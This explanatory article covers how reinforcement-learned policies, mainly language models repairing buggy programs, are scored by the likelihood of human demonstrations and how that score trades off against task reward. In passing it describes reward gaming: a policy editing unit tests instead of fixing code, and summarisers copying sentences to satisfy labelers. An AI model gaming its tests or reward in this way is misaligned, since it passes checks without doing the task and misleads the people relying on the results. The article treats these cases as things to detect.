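# Scoring reinforcement-learned policies by the likelihood of human demonstrations, and the trade-off with task reward

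## Policies, demonstrations and the likelihood score

In machine learning, a policy is a model that gives a probability to each possible action in a given situation. In chess, the situation is a position and the actions are the legal moves. For a language model, the situation is a text and the actions are its possible continuations. Developers often train policies by reinforcement learning. The policy tries actions, a scoring rule gives each outcome a number called the reward, and the training algorithm raises the probability of actions that led to higher rewards. An evaluator can judge the policy by its reward. If records exist of people acting in the same situations, the evaluator can also measure how probable the policy makes those people's actions, and this score can fall while the reward rises, or the reverse.

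### A model that fixes bugs

In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), Damani, Puri and colleagues trained language models to repair short Python programs. Each example has a problem statement, a buggy program, a set of unit tests (checks that run the program and compare its output with the right answer) and a human-written fix. The examples come from *RunBugRun* (2023), Prenner and Robbes's collection of programming-contest submissions. Prenner and Robbes ran the submissions against the tests and removed supposedly correct ones that failed.

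One of the buggy programs contains two errors. It stores the result of calling `.sort()` on a list of numbers, but that result is `None` because Python's `.sort()` reorders the list in place. It also uses `(-1)^i` for a power of −1, where Python needs `**`. The program can be repaired by moving the sort to its own line and changing the operator, or replaced with a new solution.

The language model is the policy in this task. Given the problem and the buggy program, it gives a probability to every text it could write as a fix. The task reward is 1 if the new program passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. The person's fix is a human demonstration, a recorded example of what someone did in a situation the policy can also face.

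Behavioural cloning, which language-model researchers call supervised fine-tuning, trains the policy to make the recorded human actions as probable as possible. It maximises the average of ln π(a | s) over the demonstrations, where s is the situation, a is the human action and π(a | s) is the policy's probability of that action. This average does not measure whether the policy's own fixes work.

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning starts from a model that can already write plausible code and maximises the expected reward. The policy writes several candidate fixes, the tests grade them, and the algorithm shifts probability towards the candidates that passed. A two-character correction that passes gets the same reward of 1 as a complete rewrite. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, the reward-trained model tended to rewrite whole programs, while the cloned model made small edits that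 often failed.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting point. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, subtracted it from the reward r:

modified reward = r(s, a) − β ln [π(a | s) / ρ(a | s)]

The reference policy ρ is the model that training starts from or that the penalty keeps π close to, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An action loses reward if it is much more probable under π than under ρ.

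### The score and related measures

Demonstration likelihood is the average log-probability that a policy gives to held-out human demonstrations, meaning demonstrations that nobody used to train it. For N of them:

demonstration likelihood = (1/N) Σ ln π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

To compute the likelihood score, an evaluator presents the situation to the policy and reads off the probability it assigns to the person's action. The policy does not act during this process. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, their logarithms are zero or negative, and values nearer zero mean better prediction. Natural logarithms give values in nats. A human action with probability 0.5 contributes −0.69 nats, and one with probability 0.05 contributes −3.00 nats.

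A language model treats a bug fix as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of the whole fix is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so the log-probability of the fix is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses the same sum to compare agents before and after reinforcement learning, though it scores actions taken by models rather than by people. If a human fix has 200 tokens and the policy gives each a probability of 0.9, the log-probability of the fix is about −21 nats, which is a probability below one in a billion. Even a good policy can give a long text a tiny probability, so how to account for length is one of several practical choices in measurement.

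Cross-entropy is demonstration likelihood with the sign reversed, so lower is better. Perplexity is e raised to the cross-entropy. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to the uncertainty of a fair coin, and a perplexity of 6 to that of a fair die. Cross-entropy and perplexity determine each other, and *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats them as equivalent. Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the policy's most probable action is the one the person took. It ignores the size of the probabilities.

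Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was writing about pretraining loss, which is the cross-entropy of a language model on text or code before any further training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes the data behind that essay, which are the log-perplexities of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed held-out sample of the company's own code. Demonstration likelihood uses the same arithmetic, but evaluators compute it for the policy that comes out of reinforcement learning, usually to find out how much that stage has changed the policy. Pretraining loss does not depend on that later stage, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

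### Why the score has a floor

People in the same situation do different things, and no policy can tell in advance which of them will do what. Write h(a) for the share of people who take action a in some situation. The expected cross-entropy there is −Σ h(a) ln π(a). Replacing ln π(a) by ln h(a) − ln [h(a)/π(a)] splits the sum in two:

−Σ h(a) ln π(a) = −Σ h(a) ln h(a) + Σ h(a) ln [h(a)/π(a)]

cross-entropy = entropy of human behaviour + KL(human ‖ policy)

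The entropy term does not contain π. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) makes the same split for text prediction, where the entropy depends only on the data. The other term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Cross-entropy therefore cannot fall below the entropy, and a policy reaches that minimum only by reproducing the human frequencies exactly.

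Suppose people choose A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. The lowest possible cross-entropy is −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673 nats. A policy that gives A 80% and B 20% has a cross-entropy of −0.6 ln 0.8 − 0.4 ln 0.2 = 0.778 nats. The difference, 0.105 nats, is KL(human ‖ policy), the forward KL, and it is the only part of the score that a better policy could remove. The table shows other policies for the same population.

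| Policy's split between A and B | Cross-entropy (nats) | Perplexity | Forward KL | KL(policy ‖ human) | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 0.673 | 1.96 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| 40/60 | 0.754 | 2.13 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 40% |
| 80/20 | 0.778 | 2.18 | 0.105 | 0.092 | 60% |
| 99/1 | 1.848 | 6.35 | 1.175 | 0.459 | 60% |
| 100/0 | infinite | infinite | infinite | 0.511 | 60% |

The 80/20 policy prefers the option that most people choose, and its top-1 accuracy of 60% is the highest possible here. Yet its cross-entropy is worse than that of a coin toss (0.693), and worse even than that of the 40/60 policy, which prefers the less popular option. Its overconfidence in A worsens its cross-entropy because two in five people choose B. Top-1 accuracy stays at 60% from the perfect policy down to the one that never picks B, so it can't be used to detect sharpening, a shift of probability towards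 options that the policy already preferred. Evaluators have reason to report both measures. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, scored models by the likelihood of people's responses in psychology experiments, then also looked at accuracy to check whether the models had merely become more deterministic.

Nobody knows the floor for bug fixes. The data contain one human fix per buggy program, and there are far too many possible fixes to tabulate h(a). As *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains, an average over recorded actions still estimates the cross-entropy, because those actions are samples from the human distribution. But the average does not show how much of the cross-entropy is entropy. Pretraining loss has the same problem. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026),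 in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list an unknown floor among the difficulties that Pachocki concedes. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) inferred a floor by fitting a curve to the loss as compute grew and taking the constant towards which the curve levelled out. That constant estimates the entropy only under assumptions about unlimited data and compute.

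Comparing two policies on the same demonstrations avoids the problem, because the entropy is the same for both. It cancels when one cross-entropy is subtracted from the other, so the difference in cross-entropy equals the difference in forward KL. The entropy does not cancel across different sets of demonstrations, so a policy with a cross-entropy of 0.9 nats on one game may be closer to people than a policy with 0.5 nats on another.

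The floor also depends on what the record of each situation includes, so two evaluations of the same players can have different floors. If 60% of players are beginners who all choose A and the rest are experts who all choose B, the entropy of their choices is 0.673 nats when the record omits their ratings and zero when it includes them. Adding information to the record never raises the floor on average.

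### The two directions of KL

Swapping the two distributions changes the KL divergence. In the 80/20 example, KL(policy ‖ human) is 0.8 ln (0.8/0.6) + 0.2 ln (0.2/0.4) = 0.092 nats, while the forward KL is 0.105 nats. The difference is small in this example but very large in the last two rows of the table.

Forward KL averages over what people do. It is large when the policy gives little probability to an action people often take, and infinite when the policy gives zero probability to something people do. KL(policy ‖ human) averages over what the policy does, and it is large when the policy often takes actions that people rarely take. Leaving out a human option adds comparatively little to KL in this direction, which is why the policy that always picks A has a value of only 0.511. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) uses the customary names. Minimising forward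 KL is "mode-covering", because the model has to spread its probability over everything the target does, while minimising the other direction is "mode-seeking", because the model can concentrate its probability on one common option.

Adding a third action, C, that no person ever takes shows the opposite weakness. If a policy assigns 10% of its probability to C and divides the rest between A and B in the human ratio, its forward KL is ln(1/0.9), again 0.105 nats, but its KL(policy ‖ human) is infinite.

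The penalty used in reinforcement learning fine-tuning also puts the policy first, but compares it with a reference policy instead of with people, so "reverse KL" in this setting means KL(policy ‖ reference). A reference model is used because it gives a probability for any text, whereas nobody can look up how likely people are to write a given program. Damani and colleagues point out that the penalty favours human-like behaviour if the reference itself comes from human demonstrations. Even if the reference matched people perfectly, the asymmetry would remain, since a policy at 99/1 would incur a reverse KL of 0.459 nats but lose 1.175 nats of demonstration likelihood.

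### Reasons for wanting a human-like policy

Some policies operate around people who have to predict what they will do. A driver at a junction predicts what another car will do from experience with human drivers, and a policy that drives well but strangely makes that prediction wrong. Similarly, a programmer reviewing a patch expects the change to be near the fault. Damani and colleagues argue that a fix has little value to that programmer if it replaces a whole function with correct but unrecognisable code, even though it passes every test.

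In other uses, the goal is to resemble humans. Binz and colleagues want models that reproduce human behaviour, including its errors and variance, so that trainee psychiatrists can practise on simulated patients, teachers can plan a curriculum around simulated learners, and officials can test government policies before introducing them. A model that always gives the correct answer would be useless as a simulated pupil. For these purposes, demonstration likelihood is close to the objective itself, at least for single responses.

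A drop in the score can also be a sign that a policy is exploiting its reward. Many rewards are proxies that only approximate what the designers want. Ziegler and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which of four texts a person would prefer, and their penalty was partly meant to keep the policy within the range where those predictions were valid. If a policy finds a trick that people do not use, such as editing the tests instead of solving the problem, the probability it puts on the trick is taken away from human solutions, and demonstration likelihood falls. The drop is small at first. By the arithmetic of option C, a trick that takes up 10% of the policy's probability lowers the score by 0.105 nats, and one that takes up 90% lowers it by 2.3. A better method that people have not discovered would lower the score in the same way, so somebody still has to look at what the policy is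 doing.

Finally, rewards omit some of what people want from a policy. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge the style of short continuations of book excerpts, and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. They didn't need to write a rule for coherence because the reference model had learned from coherent text. Damani and colleagues make a similar argument for training on demonstrations, since readable code and consistent style are hard to express as a number but common in what people write. Training on reward alone does not encourage a policy to keep these qualities, which is one way reward can rise while likelihood drops.

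### The case against people as a target

Human behaviour includes mistakes. A chess policy that finds a winning move most players miss should play it, but the more probable it makes that move, the lower its demonstration likelihood in that position. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025) acknowledges that the quality of the demonstrations often limits imitation learning and that the resulting agents do not match reward-trained ones. Binz and colleagues attribute part of the gap between people and reasoning models to training for correct answers, which may overwrite the biases in human judgement. Losing those biases would be an improvement for someone who wants help with a tax return.

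How far the objection applies depends mostly on whether the reward covers everything that matters. In chess it very nearly does, and likeness to people has no value of its own if nobody has to learn from the program or play alongside it. Summarising is a harder case. The labelers whom Ziegler and colleagues hired preferred the model's summaries to reference summaries written by people, but not to the first three sentences of the article. The models had become "smart copiers", in the paper's phrase, which lifted whole sentences from the source, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. A high reward was therefore weak evidence that the policy had surpassed people at summarising, or that people were a poor target for it.

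An evaluator can answer part of the objection by selecting the demonstrations, for example by keeping only human bug fixes that pass the tests or only chess games played by grandmasters. The policy is then compared with what capable people do rather than what people typically do. This suits a coding assistant but would make a simulation of ordinary pupils or patients less accurate.

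## What happens to likelihood when reward goes up

Training for reward can raise or lower the likelihood of human demonstrations. If training uses a reverse-KL penalty and finds the best possible policy, a short formula gives the size and direction of the change. Real training often falls short of that policy, but the formula still provides a baseline for identifying results that need explaining.

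### The best policy under a penalty

Take a single situation and write r(a) for the reward of action a. With the penalty included, training maximises

J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) − β KL(π ‖ ρ)

The policy with the highest J is

π\*(a) = ρ(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ ρ(a) exp(r(a)/β)

The operation statisticians call exponential tilting multiplies the reference probability of each action by exp(r(a)/β), so actions with more reward get a larger multiplier. Dividing by the normaliser Z makes the probabilities sum to 1 again.

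The proof takes two lines. Taking logarithms in the definition of π\* and rearranging gives r(a) = β ln [π\*(a)/ρ(a)] + β ln Z. Putting this into J gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero if π equals π\* and negative otherwise. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces the result to control theory in the 2000s and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it independently. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the result as Bayes' rule, in which the reference policy is the prior belief, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π\* is the updated belief. They point out that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single output with the highest reward, even if the reward function captures human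 preferences perfectly.

Suppose the reference policy chooses A 60% of the time and B 40%, and A earns a reward of 1 while B earns 0. With β = 1, the weight of A becomes 0.6 × 2.718 = 1.631, the weight of B stays at 0.4, and Z is 2.031. The best policy therefore chooses A 80.3% of the time. With β = 0.25, it chooses A 98.8% of the time. Because A was already the more likely choice, the reward only sharpens the reference policy's existing preference.

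### The change in demonstration likelihood

The definition of π\* also shows what happens to any one action. Its log-probability changes by r(a)/β − ln Z. Averaging over what people do gives the change in demonstration likelihood:

change = E_human[r]/β − ln Z

Each demonstration's log-likelihood gains an amount proportional to its own reward and loses ln Z, which is the same for every demonstration. Dymetman states the equation with its sign reversed, as an increase in KL(human ‖ policy). The equation depends on human behavior only through the average reward of people's actions.

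If the reference policy already matches people exactly, the change cannot be positive, because the forward KL starts at zero and cannot fall. E_human[r] is then the average reward under the reference, and ln Z is the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) under the reference. The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so ln Z is at least E_human[r]/β, with equality only if every action that the reference takes has the same reward. In the example with A and B, if people also split 60/40, the change is 0.6 − 0.709 = −0.109 nats at β = 1 and 2.4 − 3.501 = −1.101 nats at β = 0.25.

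A reference policy that differs from people leaves room for improvement. To see when the improvement stops, replace 1/β by λ and differentiate the change with respect to λ. The slope is

E_human[r] − E_π\*[r]

which is the demonstrators' average reward minus the policy's. As developers weaken the penalty, λ grows and the policy's average reward rises. Demonstration likelihood rises with it for as long as the policy earns less than the demonstrators, peaks when the two are equal, and falls from then on. Dymetman proves that the peak is at this point whatever the distribution of rewards. The same condition holds for averages over many situations that share one β, although likelihood may be rising in some of them and falling in others.

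Before training, developers can run the reward function on the demonstrations and on samples from the reference policy in the same situations. If the samples already score as high as the demonstrations, even perfect training will lower the likelihood of the demonstrations.

### An example with normally distributed rewards

The size of the rise and fall depends on how the rewards are distributed. Suppose that the rewards of the reference policy's actions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Tilting multiplies the density, which is proportional to exp(−r²/2), by exp(r/β). Completing the square gives

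−r²/2 + r/β = −(r − 1/β)²/2 + 1/(2β²)

The tilted rewards are again normal with standard deviation 1, but their mean is now 1/β, and ln Z is 1/(2β²). Call the gain in average reward G, so that G = 1/β. If the demonstrators' actions earn d more on average than the reference policy's, the formula becomes

change in demonstration likelihood = dG − G²/2

The table gives the change in nats.

| Gain from training, G | Demonstrators equal the reference (d = 0) | Demonstrators ahead by 1 (d = 1) | Demonstrators ahead by 2 (d = 2) |
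|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.125 | +0.375 | +0.875 |
| 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| 2 | −2.0 | 0 | +2.0 |
| 3 | −4.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 |

With d = 0, the likelihood falls from the start. With d = 1, it rises by half a nat, returns to its starting value at G = 2 and then keeps falling. Early in training, the policy mainly shifts probability away from low-reward actions that people seldom take, and some of that probability goes to actions people do take. Once the policy earns more reward than the demonstrators, further gains have to come from actions better than the demonstrators' average, and most of what people do becomes less likely. The gain in likelihood grows in proportion to G and the loss in proportion to G², so the loss eventually exceeds the gain.

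These numbers assume normal rewards, a fixed reward function and perfect optimisation, so they illustrate a mechanism and do not forecast the behaviour of any real system. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) does report a similar rise and fall in chess, where weakening the regularisation towards a human-imitating policy first improved and then worsened the prediction of human moves.

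In the normal case, the reverse KL of the tilted policy is G²/2, which also gives a rough estimate of how far typical training raises reward. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and adjusted β during training to reach a reverse KL of 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment. If the rewards had been normal and the optimisation perfect, these values would correspond to gains of 3.5 and 4.5 standard deviations. The likelihood of human text would then have fallen unless people's continuations beat the reference by more than half those gains, or 1.7 and 2.2 standard deviations, and few ordinary book passages are that vivid or cheerful.

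Better algorithms can't achieve the same gain with less divergence. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that the gain is at most √(2σ² KL(π ‖ ρ)) if the tails of the reward distribution under the reference are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ². The tilted policy in the normal example reaches this limit exactly. Heavier tails allow a larger gain for the same KL.

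### Pass-or-fail rewards

Many tasks have a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, like the unit tests in the bug-fixing task. If the reference policy succeeds with probability p, then Z = (1 − p) + p exp(1/β), and the best policy succeeds with probability μ = p exp(1/β)/Z. Dymetman (2026) argues in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that developers should think in terms of μ, because the effect of β depends on the reference policy. Reaching a 90% success rate takes a β of 0.23 if the reference policy succeeds 10% of the time, but 0.45 if it succeeds half the time.

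Tilting multiplies the probability of every successful output by μ/p and of every failed output by (1 − μ)/(1 − p). If a share m of the human demonstrations succeed, the likelihood therefore changes by

m ln(μ/p) + (1 − m) ln [(1 − μ)/(1 − p)]

When all the demonstrations succeed, the second term is zero and the likelihood never falls. As β shrinks, the gain in log-likelihood rises towards ln(1/p), and the policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference policy conditioned on success. The bug-fixing data are close to this case, since Prenner and Robbes screened the human fixes with the tests. Under perfect training, the policy would rewrite whole programs more often if rewrites passed more often than small edits. The human fixes would still become more likely, because the probability of every passing fix, long or short, would rise by the same factor. A drop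 in the likelihood of passing human fixes would therefore indicate that training had not reached the ideal policy.

If a few demonstrations are failures, raising reward far enough still lowers demonstration likelihood. Suppose the reference succeeds half the time and people succeed 90% of the time. Demonstration likelihood is 0.37 nats above its starting value when the policy also succeeds 90% of the time. The gain shrinks to 0.22 nats at a success rate of 99% and disappears at 99.9%, where the policy has divided the probability of each failed demonstration by 500. An evaluator who keeps failed attempts in the test set should expect the score to get worse as the policy's success rate approaches 100%, and can report successful and failed demonstrations separately to see whether the failures explain the whole drop.

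### A small reverse KL can hide a large forward KL

The reverse KL, KL(policy ‖ reference), which developers usually watch during training, can be small even when the policy has dropped an action that the reference sometimes takes. Suppose the reference gives an action 1% probability, and the policy drops it but leaves the proportions of the others unchanged. The reverse KL is then only −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, while KL(reference ‖ policy) is infinite.

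Best-of-n sampling produces a large gap between the two divergences without reducing any response's probability to zero. The method draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. To compute both divergences, describe each response by its rank u, the share of the reference's responses that have a lower reward. If rewards are continuous, so ties never happen, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the reference. The best of n responses has a rank below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. The density of the best response's rank is the derivative, n uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the factor by which best-of-n sampling changes the probability of a response at rank u.

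The reverse KL is the average logarithm of this factor over the winners:

KL(policy ‖ reference) = ∫ n uⁿ⁻¹ ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

because the average of ln u over the winners is −1/n. For the other direction, the average runs over the reference's own responses, where ln u averages −1, and the sign changes:

KL(reference ‖ policy) = −∫ ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = n − 1 − ln n

| n | KL(policy ‖ reference), nats | KL(reference ‖ policy), nats | Factor applied to a median response |
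|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.61 | 1/2 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 12.2 | 1/2,048 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 58.8 | about 7 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

The first divergence grows like the logarithm of n, and the second grows almost linearly with n, reaching 58.8 nats at n = 64. At that n, a response of median quality is selected only if the other 63 all rank below it, which almost never happens. The worst responses lose the most likelihood, and the lowest-ranked tenth accounts for about a third of the 58.8 nats. If the reference policy matched people exactly, the average log-likelihood of human demonstrations would also fall by 58.8 nats.

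Better demonstrators reduce the loss in likelihood but do not remove it. Suppose people's responses are distributed like the best of four samples from the reference. The expected log-likelihood of their demonstrations under a best-of-n policy then differs from that under the reference by ln n − (n − 1)/4. This is a gain of 0.64 nats at n = 4, but a loss of 0.98 at n = 16 and 11.6 at n = 64.

Two policies with the same reverse KL and similar reward can have very different forward KLs. If rewards are normally distributed, best-of-64 sampling raises the average reward by about 2.3 standard deviations, and an exponentially tilted policy with the same reverse KL of 3.17 nats raises it by 2.5. The two are therefore close together on a chart of reward against reverse KL. The tilted policy's forward KL is also 3.17 nats, because the two directions are equal for normal distributions with the same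 spread. For best-of-64 sampling, the forward KL is more than 18 times as large as the reverse KL.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that ln n − (n − 1)/n, which researchers had for years treated as always exact, is only an upper bound on the reverse KL of best-of-n sampling when the number of possible responses is finite. In its counterexample, there are two equally likely responses, one good and one bad. Best-of-n sampling returns the bad one with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the reverse KL never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The forward KL still grows with n, reaching 21.5 nats at n = 64. Mroueh later proved that the reverse KL expression is exact for continuous rewards under mild conditions, and that the forward KL is then n − 1 − ln n.

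According to Beirami and colleagues, the expression is accurate if n² times the probability of the likeliest response is far below 1. Long texts often meet this condition, but chess moves do not because a few dozen legal moves share all the probability. They also treat a small reverse KL as a sign that a policy has largely kept the abilities of its reference. That may be reasonable for abilities that show in the policy's typical output, but a small reverse KL does not show that the policy has largely kept the probability its reference gave to what people wrote.

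### When training misses the optimum

Ziegler and colleagues measured how close training came to π\* in an experiment with a known reward, a classifier's score for positive sentiment. They estimated the optimum by drawing many continuations from the reference policy and weighting them by exp(r/β). After training on two million continuations, the policy earned noticeably less reward than the optimum at the same KL, but more training closed most of the gap. Runs with the same β but different random seeds also ended with quite different reverse KLs, so β is not a reliable measure of how far a particular policy has moved from the reference policy.

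A nearly optimal policy may still have a much worse likelihood than π\*. By the equation for J, a policy whose objective value is ε below the best has KL(π ‖ π\*) = ε/β. This divergence again averages over the policy's own behaviour, so it can be small even when the policy gives far less probability than π\* to some of the things people do.

Sometimes the training code does not apply the intended penalty at all. The code can't sum over all possible texts, so it estimates the KL from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares two estimators. K1 is ln(π/ρ) for each sampled token. K3 is ρ/π − 1 − ln(ρ/π), which varies less from sample to sample. Both give the right KL on average. Programmers can subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss, which is the quantity that training minimises. This choice changes the gradient, which is the direction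 in which training adjusts the model.

When the model learned from its own fresh samples, only K1 in the reward gave the right gradient. K1 in the loss has an average gradient of zero, so it does not act as a penalty, and it made some training runs unstable. K3 in the reward led to collapse. K3 in the loss was stable, but its gradient was not the intended one. This last version is common because GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an algorithm for training language models to reason, uses it. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) identifies its gradient as that of the KL in the opposite direction, with the reference first. The penalty then discourages the policy from abandoning tokens that the reference would use, at least in texts that the policy begins. That should protect demonstration likelihood better than the textbook penalty, but the formula for π\* no longer applies.

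Other developers leave the penalty out. With a pass-or-fail reward, every policy that always succeeds then earns the same reward, including one that writes the same correct answer every time. The theory does not predict which of these policies training will find, so it does not predict the likelihood of human demonstrations either.

### When the network cannot represent the optimum

The derivation allows π to be any distribution, but a neural network can only represent some of them. Dymetman studied the consequences in a model small enough to calculate exactly. Its outputs are sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence passes if its first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 sequences pass, and the reference policy produces a passing sequence about 35% of the time. The trained policy's choice of the third symbol can depend on the second symbol but not on the first, so the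 policy cannot produce all the passing sequences in the right proportions.

As β shrank, the policy avoided the handicap by repeating symbols. At β = 0.2 it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on 000 alone. Its success rate approached 100%, but the forward KL from the filtered model to the policy rose to about 6.3 nats.

If the demonstrators in this toy world always succeed and otherwise choose as the reference does, an unrestricted policy would raise the likelihood of their demonstrations by up to ln(1/0.35), or 1.05 nats. The restricted policy would lower it by about 5.2 nats, so the limit on capacity turns the predicted increase into a decrease.

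Dymetman stresses that the same restricted family contains a policy with a forward KL of only 1.02 nats, and blames the training objective for not finding it. But that policy succeeds only 39% of the time, hardly more often than the reference. In this example, no policy in the restricted family achieves both high reward and high likelihood, so a different objective would only have gained likelihood by giving up reward. A more capable network would remove this trade-off, but training might still collapse. When Dymetman let the third symbol depend on both earlier ones, the network could represent the filtered model, but gradient-based training from the reference still collapsed at very small β.

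Large language models have far more capacity than this, so it is an open question how far the result applies to them. Even for them, some rules about a whole text are hard to follow one token at a time while keeping the reference's variety, whereas repeating one reliable solution is always easy.

### When the reward comes from the demonstrations

The formula treats the reward as fixed before training. If developers instead fit the reward function to the demonstrations, they can choose r to maximize E_human[r]/β − ln Z, which is the gain in demonstration likelihood. The trade-off then disappears by construction on the training data, so developers need held-out demonstrations to test whether the gain generalizes.

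Reward models trained on preferences are a less direct case. Their training data record which of two texts a person preferred. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that reinforcement learning on such a reward model can give the same policy as fitting the policy directly to the preferences by maximum likelihood. The proof assumes perfect optimisation and a reward model that can express the same set of functions as the policy. Both methods then maximise the likelihood of people's preferences, which is different from the likelihood of their writing. People can prefer texts that they would rarely write, as did the labelers who chose copied sentences over human summaries, so a policy that fits their preferences perfectly may still give a low probability to human writing.

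### Tasks with many steps

So far, each response has counted as a single action with a single reward. In a game or a drive, an action also affects what happens later. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the optimum for this case. At each step, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by exp(Q\*/β) and renormalizes them. Here Q\*(s, a) is the expected reward from taking action a in situation s and acting optimally afterwards, minus the penalties at later steps. The likelihood formula is the same at each step, with Q\* in place of r. To use it, an evaluator would need Q\* for the actions people took, which is much harder to obtain than a game's final score.

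The simple version holds for text because, as Swamy and colleagues describe, writing a token just adds it to the text, with no element of chance. When the tilting factors of successive tokens are multiplied, the intermediate terms cancel and leave exp(r/β)/Z for the whole text. These terms don't cancel when chance plays a part. For example, tilting whole card games by their results would make good deals more common, which no policy can do.

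Demonstration likelihood also covers different situations from average reward, because it is computed on the situations that people got into rather than those the policy gets into. A driving policy could earn more reward by avoiding a difficult junction, but its likelihood score would still depend on how well it predicts the actions of people who drove through.

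## How to compute the score

The formula for demonstration likelihood is short, but two evaluators can get very different scores for the same policy if they use demonstrations from different people, average over different units, or use different rules for actions the policy never takes.

### Choosing the people and splitting the data

An evaluator first decides whose behaviour the policy should predict, such as that of experts, typical users or players at one level of skill. One skill label per person can be too coarse. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) models people whose skill varies by situation, so that one may be good at washing dishes and another at vacuuming. The method needs only a record of who produced each demonstration, without ratings, and it outperformed competing methods in 21 of 23 settings. Evaluators should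 keep an anonymous identifier for every demonstrator, because the data split and the confidence intervals also depend on it.

The score also depends on which players and moves the data includes. In chess, Jacob and colleagues tested a separate model for each rating band. They left out the first ten plies of each game (a ply is one player's move) and moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock. Including memorised openings or rushed moves would change both the score and its floor.

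Next, the evaluator decides what to keep out of training. Binz and colleagues held out 10% of the participants in each dataset, up to 100 people, so their test set contains new people doing experiments that also appear in training. Damani and colleagues split their data by coding problem, so their 22,000 training examples and 500 test examples share no problems, although the test set can contain several programs for the same problem. With a random split, a policy could have been trained on one contestant's fix and tested on another's fix for the same problem. Jacob and colleagues trained on professional Go games from 1900 to 2014 and tested on games from 2015 and 2016, which also checks whether predictions stay accurate as people change how they play.

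Test problems should also stay out of reinforcement learning. A policy trained on a problem may have converged on one passing solution, which changes the probability it assigns to the human fix even if that fix never appeared in training.

Any of these splits can leave near-duplicates in both the training and test sets. Two contest programs may differ only in their variable names, and two chess games may follow the same line for twenty moves. An evaluator can put the demonstrations into a standard form, for example by renaming variables in order of appearance, and drop test items that match a training item. A language model's pretraining data are harder to check, so demonstrations recorded after the model's training cutoff are safer. If the reference policy has memorised some demonstrations and reinforcement learning weakens that memory, the score drops for a reason that has little to do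 with behaviour.

### The unit of the average

The score can cover a token, an action or a whole episode, such as a game. For an episode, the evaluator adds up the log-probabilities the policy assigns to the person's actions and leaves out dice rolls, opponents' moves and anything else the policy does not control.

Binz and colleagues scored each response as a unit. Each of their transcripts holds the instructions, the stimuli and everything one participant did in a session, with markers around the participant's responses. The model read all of the preceding text, including the person's earlier responses, but only the marked parts counted towards the score. Without this step, known as masking the prompt, the score would largely measure how well the model predicts the experimenters' instructions. Binz and colleagues summed the log-probabilities of the tokens in each response, then averaged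 these sums over responses.

Other averages give very different numbers. Suppose one human answer has 2 tokens and a total log-probability of −2, and another has 100 tokens and a total of −10.

| Average | Calculation | Result (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Per response | (−2 − 10)/2 | −6.00 |
| Per token, all answers pooled | (−2 − 10)/102 | −0.12 |
| Per token within each answer, then over answers | (−1 − 0.1)/2 | −0.55 |

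*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) defines both per-token versions. Pooling doesn't change the ranking of policies that share a tokeniser, because it divides every policy's total by the same number. Averaging within each answer first changes which policy scores best. The expected score is then Σ h(a) ln π(a)/|a|, where |a| is the length of answer a, and it is highest when π(a) is proportional to h(a)/|a|. If people give a one-token answer half the time and a ten-token answer half the time, the best-scoring policy gives the short answer 91% of the time.

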